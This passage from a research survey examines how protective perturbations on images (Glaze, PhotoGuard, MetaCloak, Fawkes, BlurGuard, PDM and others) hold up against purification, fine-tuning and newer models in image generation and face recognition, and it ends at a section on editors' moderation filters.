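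Even attacks aimed directly at the pixel-space models failed, which was worse for protectors than a failure to transfer. Xue and Chen attribute the weakness of latent models to the encoder, citing measurements in which it made a perturbation up to ten times as large. In a pixel-space model, the small perturbation reaches the denoiser without being enlarged, and the denoiser has already learned to handle noise of many strengths.

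They also used a pixel-space model to clean protected pictures. For pictures protected with AdvDM, the FID of later edits fell from 297 to 161, about the same as the 166 for unprotected pictures. Pixel-space models are not completely robust, however. In 2025, Shih, Peng and colleagues published *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, an attack designed for them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* counts the attack's transfer tests as tests on related models.

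### Reusing a person from one photograph

Modern editors can place a person in a new scene using a single photograph, which once required fine-tuning on several pictures. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested protections against this use on 150 tasks. Human raters judged that FLUX.2, a large open-weight editor, completed 89% of the tasks with unprotected pictures. The paper's method, also called VETO, disrupts how the editor retrieves details from the photograph. It lowered the completion rate to 7% with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

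PhotoGuard also lowered success to 7% when the team recomputed it for FLUX.2, though with a larger and more visible change to the image. Recomputing it for FIBO-Edit, an editor from a different family, helped much less, lowering success only from 59% to 41% even with a budget of 32/255.

VETO's perturbations also worked on other models in the FLUX.2 family. Grebe and colleagues reused them on four variants, including a faster version, a smaller model and one fine-tuned on Berthe Morisot's style, in a set of 300 tasks that also included ordinary edits. According to an automated judge, the variants completed at most 6% of the tasks when the pictures were protected, compared with 67% to 77% when they were not. This matters because many people run modified copies of a popular model.

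To protect pictures from FIBO-Edit as well, the team computed a single perturbation against both editors, with a larger budget of 12/255. It held the success rate to 2% on FLUX.2 and 8% on FIBO-Edit. One perturbation can thus protect against several known editors, but computing it requires each editor's weights, and companies don't release the weights of editors like GPT-Image-2.

These tests don't cover plug-in modules such as InstantID. IDProtector, a 2025 tool, targets these modules. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists it among the protections tested on systems whose internals weren't used to create the protection.

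### When the perturbation helps the edit

A perturbation can also make an edit follow its prompt more closely. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit more than 8,000 photographs, with and without PhotoGuard. On two automated measures, the edit of the protected photograph matched its prompt at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of prompt. If PhotoGuard had made no difference, the figure should have been about 50%.

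The effect was strongest when the prompt asked for a photograph in a famous art style, with shares of 78% and 68% on the two measures. For Mist and Glaze on paintings, the shares were only 54% to 57%. Mist and Glaze mainly target fine-tuning, which these tests did not involve. The tests used the model family that the protections were designed for, so a model mismatch can't explain the result.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the model treats the perturbation as noise and replaces it with content based on the prompt. Plain random noise produced the same trend, which supports this explanation. Salman and colleagues had found the reverse for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, but their choice of starting noise favored the protector, which may explain some of the difference.

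A forger needs an edit that matches the prompt and also keeps the person or scene from the photograph. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), by two members of the same group, measured how well InstructPix2Pix, an editor built from Stable Diffusion, preserved the original picture. After one edit, unprotected pictures had an average similarity of 0.73 to the originals. The average was 0.27 for pictures protected with AdvDM, and 0.45 to 0.47 for those protected with PhotoGuard, Mist or a variant of SDS.

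The two findings are compatible, because an editor that uses less of the photograph can follow the prompt more freely. Losing the photograph's details is a real obstacle for someone trying to fake a picture of a particular person, but much less of one for someone who wants an attractive picture in a given style and doesn't care how much of the original survives.

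## Why does a small change to an image fail to protect it?

Protective perturbations fail for two main reasons. The picture has to stay recognizable to people, so it still contains most of what the adversary wants. The protector also has to choose the perturbation first, and the adversary can then pick a cleaning method, a model and a training procedure after seeing the protected image. Both problems affect any tool of this kind, however good its algorithm.

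### The picture still shows the person

A protected profile photograph is useful only if friends can still recognize the person in it, so its pixels must still contain enough information to identify that person. The perturbation works only because an image model responds to those pixels differently than people do. An adversary can reduce this difference by cleaning the picture, retraining the model or switching to another one.

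Tools that blur a face or replace it with an invented one avoid this weakness because they remove the identifying features. But *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) treats them as a separate kind of tool, since human viewers can no longer identify the person either.

The argument is stronger for faces than for brushwork. A canvas texture that varies by two or three brightness levels could disappear under a perturbation of eight. People would still recognize the painting, but someone who wants to copy the painter may need that texture. Recognizability guarantees only that the information people rely on is still there. It doesn't determine how hard that information is for a computer to recover.

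### The adversary chooses last

Let $D(x+\delta, m)$ measure how badly the adversary's result turns out when they use method $m$ on the protected picture. The method includes everything the adversary decides, such as the cleaning, the model and the training. The simplest protection tools look for the perturbation that does the most damage against one assumed method $m_0$. Once the picture is online, it faces a harder test:

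$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \min_{m \in M}\ D(x+\delta,\ m)$$

Here $b$ is the budget and $M$ is the set of methods the adversary can use. The minimum is inside because the adversary chooses $m$ after seeing the protected picture. Since $m_0$ is in $M$, the damage under the adversary's best method can't exceed the damage under $m_0$. A tool's score against one method is therefore an upper limit on its protection. New methods enlarge $M$ while the saved picture stays the same, so the picture's protection can fall over time but never rise.

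In the three-pixel example, changes of $+8$, $-8$ and $+8$ moved the code of the encoder $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ by 48 but did not move the code of the encoder $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$. A protector who expects either encoder can instead choose changes of $+3$, $-8$ and $-8$, which move the first code by 22 and the second by $-21$. Covering both encoders therefore reduces the effect on the first by more than half. An adversary who sees the protected image can still choose a third encoder, $x_2 - x_3$, whose code moves by $-8 + 8 = 0$.

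A linear encoder that ignores one pattern of change misses much of a three-pixel picture, but in a picture with 786,432 values it can still respond to almost everything else. The adversary doesn't know the exact pattern, but can learn roughly what it looks like by running the protection tool on their own pictures, as LightShed did.

Whoever moves second has the advantage, and that is not always the adversary. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that someone who changes their appearance to fool a face-recognition system already in use has the advantage, because the system's owner had to commit first.

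### Fawkes and LowKey against newer models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the order-of-moves problem clearly. In their study, the adversary is a company that collects photographs from the web and uses them to build a face-recognition system. Users perturb the photographs they post, and the company later tries to identify those users in unperturbed photographs, such as pictures from a security camera.

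The paper describes this as a game with many rounds. Users can switch to a better tool in any round, but the company keeps the photographs from all earlier rounds. Once it finds a training method that defeats the old perturbations, it can train on the old photographs and ignore new ones until it can defeat their perturbations too. This works because faces change slowly. A model trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can still reliably recognize them at 30.

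The experiments used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity had protected all their photographs in the company's collection, and the system matched new, unprotected photographs to the most similar face. The team repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. They tested Fawkes 0.3 from July 2020, Fawkes 1.0 from April 2021, and LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, all at their strongest settings.

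The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model called WebFace, which misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The team then ran the tools on photographs of other people and fine-tuned WebFace on the clean and protected versions together. The error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. The company would only need to run the tools, which were public, without knowing how they worked.

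Switching to another model often defeated the protection too. Fawkes 0.3 had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the model its developers had used to compute the perturbations. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate model and transferred to several older models, but it failed against MagFace, published in March 2021, and against a version of CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey still worked against MagFace, but the fine-tuned CLIP misidentified LowKey's users only 16% of the time, about twice its error rate on unprotected photographs.

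Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a company can just wait for better models, but the release dates support this less well than their summary suggests. MagFace, which defeated Fawkes 1.0, came out before it, and CLIP, which defeated LowKey, appeared in the same month as LowKey. These failures show that the perturbations didn't transfer to unfamiliar models, but not that a company had to wait.

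A separate experiment with ordinary object recognition gives better evidence of how the effect of perturbations changes over time. The team computed perturbations against four models available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on later models. A model from December 2015 classified 76% of clean pictures correctly but only 8% of perturbed ones. For a model from October 2020, the figures were 83% and 57%. The perturbations became much weaker over those five years, though the trend was uneven, and one 2019 model classified only 26% of perturbed pictures correctly. Even the 2020 model lost a good deal of accuracy.

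Updating a tool did not protect people who had already posted photographs with the old version's perturbation. When half of a person's photographs had the old Fawkes perturbation and half had the new one, the error rate on the new version's surrogate model was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them had the new one. A single unprotected photograph also greatly reduced the protection. A company could even use only photographs posted before the first such tool came out, in which case a perfect perturbation would not protect anyone who already had pictures online.

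The tools can also draw attention to their users. A detector trained on examples found 99.8% of the protected photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were protected. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

A company might hesitate to use a more robust model if it were less accurate for everyone else. The team avoided this problem by running MagFace first and using the robust model only when MagFace was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean photographs. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone.

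These tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs with only one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the team also counted only the system's first guess, and police may be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. Recognition is easier than personalization because the system only has to pick out a known face, while an image generator has to reproduce it. Still, in both cases the person protecting the images must act first, and Hönig and colleagues cite this earlier work when they argue that this puts artists at a disadvantage too.

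### Unlearnable training data

Research on *unlearnable examples* has a similar history. These are training pictures with small perturbations that are meant to stop a classifier from learning anything useful from them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the best-known version. Whereas AdvDM raises a model's error, they lower it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ y)\right]$$

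Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns very little from a picture on which it makes almost no error. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced a classifier's accuracy on clean test pictures from about 95% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Huang and colleagues assumed from the start that the owner cannot change the pictures after releasing them.

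The perturbation can be very simple. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that synthetic patterns work if a linear rule can sort them by class. For example, the classifier learns to recognize the pattern added to cat images instead of learning what a cat looks like, so it fails to recognize cats in images without the pattern. This is called *shortcut learning*.

Most early tests trained the classifier from scratch. A realistic adversary would instead fine-tune a pretrained model, as *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, so a lower number means better protection.

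| Protection | Trained from scratch | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 16% | 62% |
| Robust version of that method (REM) | 15% | 74% |
| Transferable version (TUE) | 11% | 83% |
| Simple separable patterns (LSP) | 14% | 54% |
| GUE | 13% | 23% |
| BAIT | 10% | 14% |

The pretrained model reached 84% on unprotected pictures, so TUE's protection was almost gone. A pretrained model can already recognize many shapes and objects, so it learns the real content more easily and is less likely to rely on the shortcut.

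BAIT, Li and colleagues' own method, computes the perturbation on a pretrained model and ties it to a wrong label. It withstood most levels of JPEG compression, whereas even light compression raised the pretrained model's accuracy on pictures protected with GUE from 23% to 61%. Only the heaviest compression undid BAIT, raising accuracy to 68%, compared with 74% for unprotected pictures compressed as heavily. These are good results, but Li and colleagues tested BAIT only against standard countermeasures, not against one designed to defeat it.

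*Data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of each picture, has defeated many other protections. *ARMOR* (2025) responded with a protection that accounts for it. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, then had a computer learn which alterations best disrupt the shortcut. Their classifier reached 80% on pictures protected with Huang and colleagues' method. Alterations chosen at random from the same large set reached 77%. The random alterations also did better than the learned ones on two protections that the computer had not trained on. Much of the recovery therefore came from varying the pictures, which took no special knowledge of the protection.

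Dang and colleagues did not include ARMOR among the six protections they tested, so it is unclear whether their method would defeat it.

### Undoing the shortcut during training

Shortcut learning may also explain how perturbations disrupt personalization. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the model associates the person's identifier, "sks", with the noise instead of the face (see the section on Anti-DreamBooth). If they are right, an adversary should be able to break this link without removing the noise from the pictures.

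Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by describing the noise with its own words in the training captions, so that the model could link the noise to those words instead of to the person's identifier. When generating pictures, they asked for images without the noise and steered the model away from poor-quality results. They scored likeness and picture quality together on a scale from −1 to 1. Their method raised the score from −0.35 to 0.10. Restoring the photographs with AI tools but training in the usual way gave −0.09, and combining the two methods gave 0.39.

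This supports the shortcut explanation, but only part of the gain came from defeating the protection, because the full method also raised the likeness score for photographs that had never been protected, from −0.13 to 0.14. The experiments covered only four people. In another test, the team computed a new perturbation designed to defeat the restoration step. The changed training made the method less sensitive to this perturbation, but the perturbation did not target the changed training itself.

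Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, changed a different part of the process. CAT stands for contrastive adversarial training. It adapts Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder to the protected pictures before the usual fine-tuning begins. The adversary adds small trainable corrections to both and minimizes

$$\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_p)) - x_p\|_2^2$$

where $x_p$ is a protected picture, $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. IMPRESS uses the same reconstruction error but changes the picture to reduce it, while CAT changes the model. The Glaze team had also tried retraining the encoder, but their approach needed pairs of clean and protected pictures. CAT needs only the protected ones.

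Peng and colleagues tested nine protections on photographs of people. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for all except Glaze, which they ran at its maximum strength. The table shows some of the results for five people from VGGFace2. The score is the likeness multiplied by the share of generated pictures that contain a face. MetaCloak is a protection designed to survive common changes to a picture.

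| Protection | Ordinary training | CAT | CAT on the decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Mist | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Glaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| MetaCloak | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

CAT raised the score for every protection, most of all for Mist. Adapting only the decoder helped much less, which suggests that the main problem is the encoder's misleading code. Peng and colleagues give no score for unprotected photographs, so we can't tell from the table whether CAT removed all of the protection. For artworks, they show only example pictures in the style of Monet, whom the stock model could already imitate.

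CAT is also direct evidence that the information is still in the picture. An AI tool that cleans a photograph may invent some of the detail it seems to recover, but CAT leaves the protected pixels unchanged, and the adapted model still learns a better likeness from them.

Peng and colleagues explain the protections differently from Liu, Chen and colleagues. Peng's group fine-tuned a model on one protected picture until it could reproduce that picture from its caption, and found that it learned the distorted code about as well as a clean one. They conclude that the denoiser learns well but the encoder gives it the wrong thing to learn. But a model trained on only one picture can memorize both the face and the noise, so this test can't rule out that a model learns the noise as a shortcut when it can't memorize both.

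The two explanations are compatible, because the encoder can turn a faint perturbation into a prominent pattern and the denoiser can then learn to associate the person's identifier with that pattern. This would explain why an adversary can weaken the protection by correcting either step.

### Trying several methods

The chance of defeating a protection rises quickly with retries, as in the five-method example from the first section. If four independent methods each have a 40% chance of defeating a protection, at least one works 87% of the time ($1 - 0.6^4$).

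In practice, the same pictures tend to be difficult for all cleaning methods, so the methods are not independent. Another method won't help much if the model copies the style poorly even from unprotected work, as it did for some of the artists in Hönig and colleagues' study. Many methods also share a step, such as adding noise, so they may fail for the same reason.

Suppose each method works 70% of the time for half of all artists and 10% of the time for the other half. The average is still 40%, but the chance that at least one of four methods works is now 99% for the first group and 34% for the second, or about 67% overall. If the methods always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 40%.

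Retrying also depends on being able to recognize a success. An adversary can do this by comparing the generated pictures with the originals. The protector usually never sees the adversary's attempts, and so can't tell whether the protection worked. (The 40% in these examples is a chance of success, so it is not comparable to Hönig and colleagues' preference scores.)

### No proof that protection is impossible

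The claim by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that perturbation tools can never protect people from face recognition isn't proven by their experiments or by the general arguments. An adversary who moves second can choose the best available method, but that method may still not be good enough. If a perturbation spoiled the results of every method the adversary had the resources to use, seeing the perturbation before choosing a method would not help. Nobody has shown whether such a perturbation can exist within a small budget.

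The fact that people can recognize a picture also doesn't prove that a computer can easily recover everything a forger needs. Evidence from newer models makes lasting protection look unlikely for faces, but it is less clear whether a painter's fine texture can be protected.

A public tool also helps the adversary, because a company can train on the tool's output and apply what it learns to everyone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness, different for each user, might prevent this. They knew of no tool that used such randomness successfully, and it would not protect users against a company that waits for a better model.

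Most of these arguments also assume an adversary who makes the effort to clean pictures, change the training or try again. Many people who copy an artist's style may not, but someone who uses a newer model may defeat an old perturbation by accident.

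## Can perturbations be made that last?

Newer protections can survive JPEG compression, resizing and mild blurring. There is much less evidence that they survive a generative model that redraws the whole picture. Protectors have tried computing the perturbation against random changes, making it coarser or finer, and attacking the purification model itself. Most of the tests used removal methods that already existed, whereas an adaptive evaluation would use one designed to defeat the protection in question. (Making a commercial editor's moderation filter reject the picture is a separate strategy, which doesn't depend on spoiling the edit.)

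### Preparing for random changes

Suppose a toy encoder turns a row of four gray pixels into a code, $z = 4x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 4x_4$. If each pixel can change by at most 8, the changes $+8, -8, +8, -8$ move the code furthest, by 80. But if the adversary shrinks the row to two pixels by averaging neighbors and then enlarges it again, these changes cancel and the code doesn't move. The coarser pattern $+8, +8, -8, -8$ moves the code by only 48, but resizing doesn't reduce that. A protector who expects the adversary to resize half the time should choose the coarser pattern, because it moves the code by 48 on average, compared with 40 for the first pattern.

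Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, apply this idea to fine-tuning. They assume an adversary who suspects that the pictures are protected, and who filters or crops them before running DreamBooth. The protector therefore trains its surrogate model on randomly changed copies of the protected pictures:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{g \sim T}\left[L_{\text{db}}(\theta,\ g(x+\delta))\right]$$

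Here $g$ is a change drawn at random from a set $T$, and $L_{\text{db}}$ is DreamBooth's training loss. To update the perturbation $\delta$, MetaCloak copies the surrogate, trains the copy for a few steps on the protected photos, as the adversary would, and then looks for pixel changes that raise the copy's error. Anti-DreamBooth trains its copy on clean photos instead. MetaCloak also uses several surrogates at different stages of training, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the details of one training run.

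Liu and colleagues report that MetaCloak outperformed earlier protections with and without such changes, and that it disrupted Replicate, a commercial training service. Park and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, found a smaller benefit. MetaCloak lowered their combined score for likeness and detectable faces from 0.406 to 0.321. After JPEG compression, the scores were 0.420 without protection and 0.338 with it, so the protection was weak but compression barely affected it. PhotoGuard was much stronger before compression, scoring 0.172, but compression raised its score to 0.408.

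The adversary can use a change that isn't in $T$. When Park and colleagues cleaned the photos with noisy upscaling, MetaCloak's score rose to 0.413, about the same as the 0.408 for unprotected photos. Preparing for so many changes also takes a lot of computation. Protecting one photo took 28 minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card, including about 18 minutes to prepare the surrogates for that person.

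### Finer and coarser perturbations

Fine patterns, which change from one pixel to the next, are *high-frequency*, while gradual changes across many pixels are *low-frequency*. Compression and blurring mainly remove high frequencies, so a coarser perturbation might survive them better. HF-ADB instead keeps the perturbation fine and makes it much stronger in places where people are less likely to notice it.

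*High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth* (Onikubo and Matsui, 2024) uses a filter to find the edges in a photo and mark 3% to 5% of its area. The perturbation can change marked pixels by up to half the full brightness range, but other pixels by at most 1%. The rest of the method is Anti-DreamBooth's alternating scheme.

They tested HF-ADB against two existing removal methods, a bilateral filter and DiffPure, neither of which was adapted to look for strong noise at edges. Their automated measures showed no significant difference between HF-ADB and Anti-DreamBooth, even though they had cut Anti-DreamBooth's budget from its usual 0.05 to 0.02 to make the total change similar. Their case for HF-ADB rests on example pictures of generated faces with unnatural patterns. They concede that the noise can be noticeable up close, and that HF-ADB failed to protect artworks even without purification.

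The noise tends to survive purification, but it hardly protects the person even before purification. With the training caption, Chen and colleagues measured a likeness of 0.65 for HF-ADB, compared with 0.69 for unprotected photos.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, make the perturbation coarser. In ordinary photographs, most of the variation is at low frequencies. Perturbations limited only by a per-pixel budget tend to add too much at high frequencies, and Kim and colleagues argue that this makes them easy to remove. BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation before adding it:

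$$\hat{x} = x + \sum_{r} M_r \odot G(\delta;\ \sigma_r)$$

Here $M_r$ marks one region of the picture, such as a face or the sky, and $G$ blurs the perturbation with strength $\sigma_r$ for that region. BlurGuard first chooses the blur strengths that keep the picture's mix of frequencies closest to the original's. It then holds them constant and computes $\delta$ with PhotoGuard's encoder loss, plus a penalty for any remaining difference in frequencies.

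The evaluation used seven removal methods, including DiffPure, GrIDPure, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. For each picture, Kim and colleagues counted only the result from the method that removed the most protection. A real adversary couldn't choose this well, because finding the best result requires comparing each one with an edit of the unprotected original. The table shows FID for 80 pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher FID means the edits differed more from edits of the originals.

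| Protection | Share kept | Before removal | After the best removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 92.9% | 116.2 | 107.9 |
| SDS | 48.4% | 189.0 | 91.5 |
| PhotoGuard | 45.6% | 202.0 | 92.2 |
| Mist | 38.9% | 233.7 | 91.0 |
| AdvDM | 38.5% | 255.6 | 98.3 |

BlurGuard kept nearly all of its effect, but that effect was much smaller to begin with. After removal, its FID was only about 10% higher than AdvDM's. Much of the effect that remained may come from purification itself, which also changes pictures that never had a perturbation. The four older protections all ended up with FIDs between 91 and 98, and the table has no score for purified pictures that were never protected.

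BlurGuard can also blur the perturbations of other tools, sometimes with a larger gain. Adding it to Mist raised Mist's FID after removal from 91.0 to 137.9. When Kim and colleagues kept the blur but dropped the frequency penalty while computing $\delta$, protection after removal rose slightly, from 107.9 to 114.0, but the perturbation became much more visible. This suggests that the blur helps the perturbation survive removal and that the penalty mostly makes it less visible.

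Choosing the best of seven methods for each picture is a demanding test, but none of the seven was designed to defeat BlurGuard. An adversary could run BlurGuard on their own pictures and train a remover on the results, as LightShed did with other tools. A perturbation that survives removal can also still fail against unfamiliar models. In the June 2026 tests of commercial editors, BlurGuard stopped fewer than one edit in ten.

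The VINE watermark, which only helps identify a picture later, provides further evidence about low frequencies. Pleimling and colleagues applied it to 1,000 pictures and set the detector to raise a false alarm on one unmarked picture in a thousand. The detector still recognized 99.1% of the marked pictures after DiffPure and 87.8% after FLUX redrew them.

The team then cropped 0.7% of each picture and resized the rest to the original dimensions, which lowered the detection rate to 6.6%. If the percentage refers to area, the crop removed a border about one pixel wide from a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Pleimling and colleagues found visible traces of the watermark along the edges and concluded that VINE depended on them. But resizing also shifts the rest of the pattern slightly, and the test doesn't separate that effect from the loss of the edges. The team still considers low frequencies promising,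 since a better design could spread the watermark more evenly.

### Attacking the purifier or the denoiser

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) targets the purification model. A protector could look for a perturbation that this model does not remove, or for one that makes it spoil the picture. The first is difficult because purification adds random noise, and the results vary more from run to run than a protected picture differs from its original. AntiPure, the paper's method, is therefore designed to make the purification model spoil the picture.

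Purifiers are hard to attack for several reasons. The purifiers that AntiPure attacks work directly on pixels, so they have no encoder to enlarge a small perturbation. They don't train on the protected picture, so they can't learn anything false from it. They also add only moderate noise, so the large shapes in the picture are already fixed when denoising begins.

This leaves the fine texture. AntiPure raises the purifier's prediction error, as AdvDM does with an image generator, and adds two goals. The first is to make the purifier's predicted clean picture contain too much fine detail, which AntiPure measures separately in small patches. The second is to make the purifier predict nearly the same noise whether it receives the right noise level or the wrong one. If the second goal is met, the purifier can no longer adjust its cleaning properly to the amount of noise.

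AntiPure's gains were modest. After GrIDPure and DreamBooth training, the likeness for people in VGGFace2 was 0.548 with AntiPure and at least 0.592 with each of four older protections. On CelebA-HQ, it was 0.611, compared with 0.642 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.694 for photos that had neither protection nor purification. At least 90% of the pictures contained a detectable face. Yang and colleagues hope that the leftover patterns will help viewers recognize the pictures as fakes. This is a much weaker form of protection than hiding who the person is, which they don't expect a perturbation of this kind to do.

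AntiPure's protection became stronger with more purification. On CelebA-HQ, the likeness fell from 0.636 after 10 iterations to 0.599 after 40, while for Anti-DreamBooth it rose from 0.602 to 0.639. An adversary who noticed this could purify less or use a different method. AntiPure's design assumes that the protector has the purifier's weights, so in this evaluation the protector knew the adversary's method in advance. In an adaptive evaluation, the adversary would instead know the protector's method in advance.

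*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) targets the middle layers of the image generator's denoiser. Earlier research had found that these layers, called the *h-space*, represent high-level features such as a person's facial appearance. Its method, HAAD, alternates between fine-tuning only these layers on the picture and changing the pixels to raise the denoising error. A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the 5.2 million weights that connect the picture to the words of the caption, compared with 97 million weights for HAAD.

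With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, HAAD-KV lowered the likeness of people in CelebA-HQ from 0.69 to 0.51 when the adversary used DreamBooth with LoRA. The best earlier method in the comparison, CAAT, lowered it to 0.55. Faces were still detectable in 90% of the pictures.

Xu and colleagues tested how well the perturbation survived when they added noise to the pictures, blurred, compressed or resized them, or ran them through an AI sharpening tool. HAAD-KV scored best after each change, sometimes by very little. But the score was an automated estimate of how bad the generated pictures looked, and it doesn't measure whether the person was still recognizable. The sharpening tool also raised AdvDM's score from 24.0 to 33.2, so some of the damage probably came from the processing itself. These changes are a weaker test than DiffPure or noisy upscaling, and Xu and colleagues did not adapt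 any of them to HAAD.

### Glaze 2.0 and 2.1

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in response to noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues had given the team their results before publication, and the team then tried the method on Glaze. In a note on the Glaze website, the team confirms that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection of version 1 and had "some impact" on version 2.0. The team describes 2.1 as 2.0 with "short term tweaks" against this method and says it plans a stronger update.

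The team argues that noisy upscaling also destroys part of the artwork. Because of the added noise, the upscaler has to estimate many of the original pixels, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's detail. The team found that faces, textured art and high-contrast art lose the most. Smooth styles with flat colors are more vulnerable because they have less detail to lose, especially if the base model already generates them well, as with anime and cartoons.

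This limits the outside evidence on version 2.0, because Hönig and colleagues' close imitations were of a cartoon-style artist. The imitations show that 2.0 can fail, but not how well it protects an oil painter with heavy brushwork.

The team's evidence for 2.1 is also limited. The team shows sample images of three kinds (detailed photographs, textured art and smoother art) but gives no ratings or success rates. It first tested its own version of noisy upscaling, then added results from Hönig and colleagues' code and acknowledged that this code produced better pictures. It still says that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions. *GLEAN* is a reason for caution because other researchers trained this remover on the output of 2.1 to defeat that version. To know how much protection 2.1 or the current 2.2 provides, artists would need ratings across many styles, like the ratings Hönig and colleagues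 collected for the original version.

### Building the remover into the protection tool

A protector who knows how the adversary will clean a picture can run the same cleaning while computing the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two of the protections they had defeated. For UnGANable, which protects photos of faces, they cleaned the picture with a model from the Stable Diffusion family after every update to the perturbation, so that the next update would start from the cleaned picture.

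The test used 17 pictures whose original protection had already been removed. The new perturbations failed to withstand removal on 83% of them, leaving about three protected. The same approach failed completely for SIREN, which marks pictures so that an artist can trace their use. Removal cut the detection rate for the new marks from 0.99 to 0.

In the UnGANable test, the measure the tool tries to raise stopped improving after four updates. Pleimling and colleagues think the cleaning step made the search unstable. The search's failure to find a lasting perturbation therefore doesn't prove that none exists, and the experiment covered very few pictures.

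A method from November 2026 had more success by preparing for simpler changes. Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model, PDM, to generate perturbations directly. It first learned to imitate 10,000 perturbations that the team had computed with the usual gradient method. The team then trained it further with a reward:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[R\big(g(x + \delta_\phi(x))\big)\right]$$

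Here $\delta_\phi(x)$ is the perturbation that PDM generates for picture $x$, and $R$ measures how strongly the protected picture pushes the denoiser's error in a chosen direction. The change $g$ is picked at random from JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and no change. PDM therefore gets a high reward only if the perturbation still works after such processing. PDM accounts for random changes once, during training, whereas MetaCloak has to do so separately for each person.

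Training took about 34 hours on one consumer graphics card, including the time to generate the 10,000 examples. After that, PDM protects a photo in about one second. The table shows the combined score for ten people from CelebA-HQ. Lower scores mean better protection. The adversary used LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and all the protections had a budget of 12/255.

| Processing before fine-tuning | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | PDM |
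|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Blurring | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Redrawing with FLUX | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

PDM kept much of its effect after light processing, even with WebP compression and blurring, which were not used in training. Training it without the random changes worsened its score after JPEG compression from 0.123 to 0.209. That version still did better than MetaCloak, so part of PDM's advantage comes from having a stronger perturbation to begin with. PDM's changes were slightly easier to see than its rivals', but a weaker version, about as visible as theirs, still protected far better.

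The two generative methods removed almost all of the protection. The results for artworks were similar. After noisy upscaling, the imitations were about as close to the artist's style with PDM (0.400) as without protection (0.402).

PDM also lost much of its effect on SDXL, a larger model in the Stable Diffusion family with a different encoder. It lowered the score there from 0.662 to 0.461, while the five older methods in that test gave no protection.

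Park and colleagues suggest adding generative purifiers and more surrogate models to PDM's training. They say this would not make PDM slower to use, but they leave open whether the protection would last. The failure with UnGANable and SIREN is a reason for doubt, although PDM's training could spread the search over thousands of pictures.

None of the removal methods in the table was tailored to PDM, and PDM's speed would make a tailored one easier to build. Park and colleagues plan to release the trained model. An adversary could then use it to make 10,000 pairs of clean and protected pictures in about three hours on one graphics card and train a remover on them. With MetaCloak, making the same number of pairs would take more than two months.

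## Can a protected image make a commercial editor refuse?

A perturbation can make a commercial editor refuse to edit a photograph. In tests from June 2026, three leading editors refused at least 88% of photographs protected this way. But the refusals come from a filter that the editor's company controls, and an adversary can avoid the filter by editing the photograph on their own computer.

### Making a photograph look forbidden

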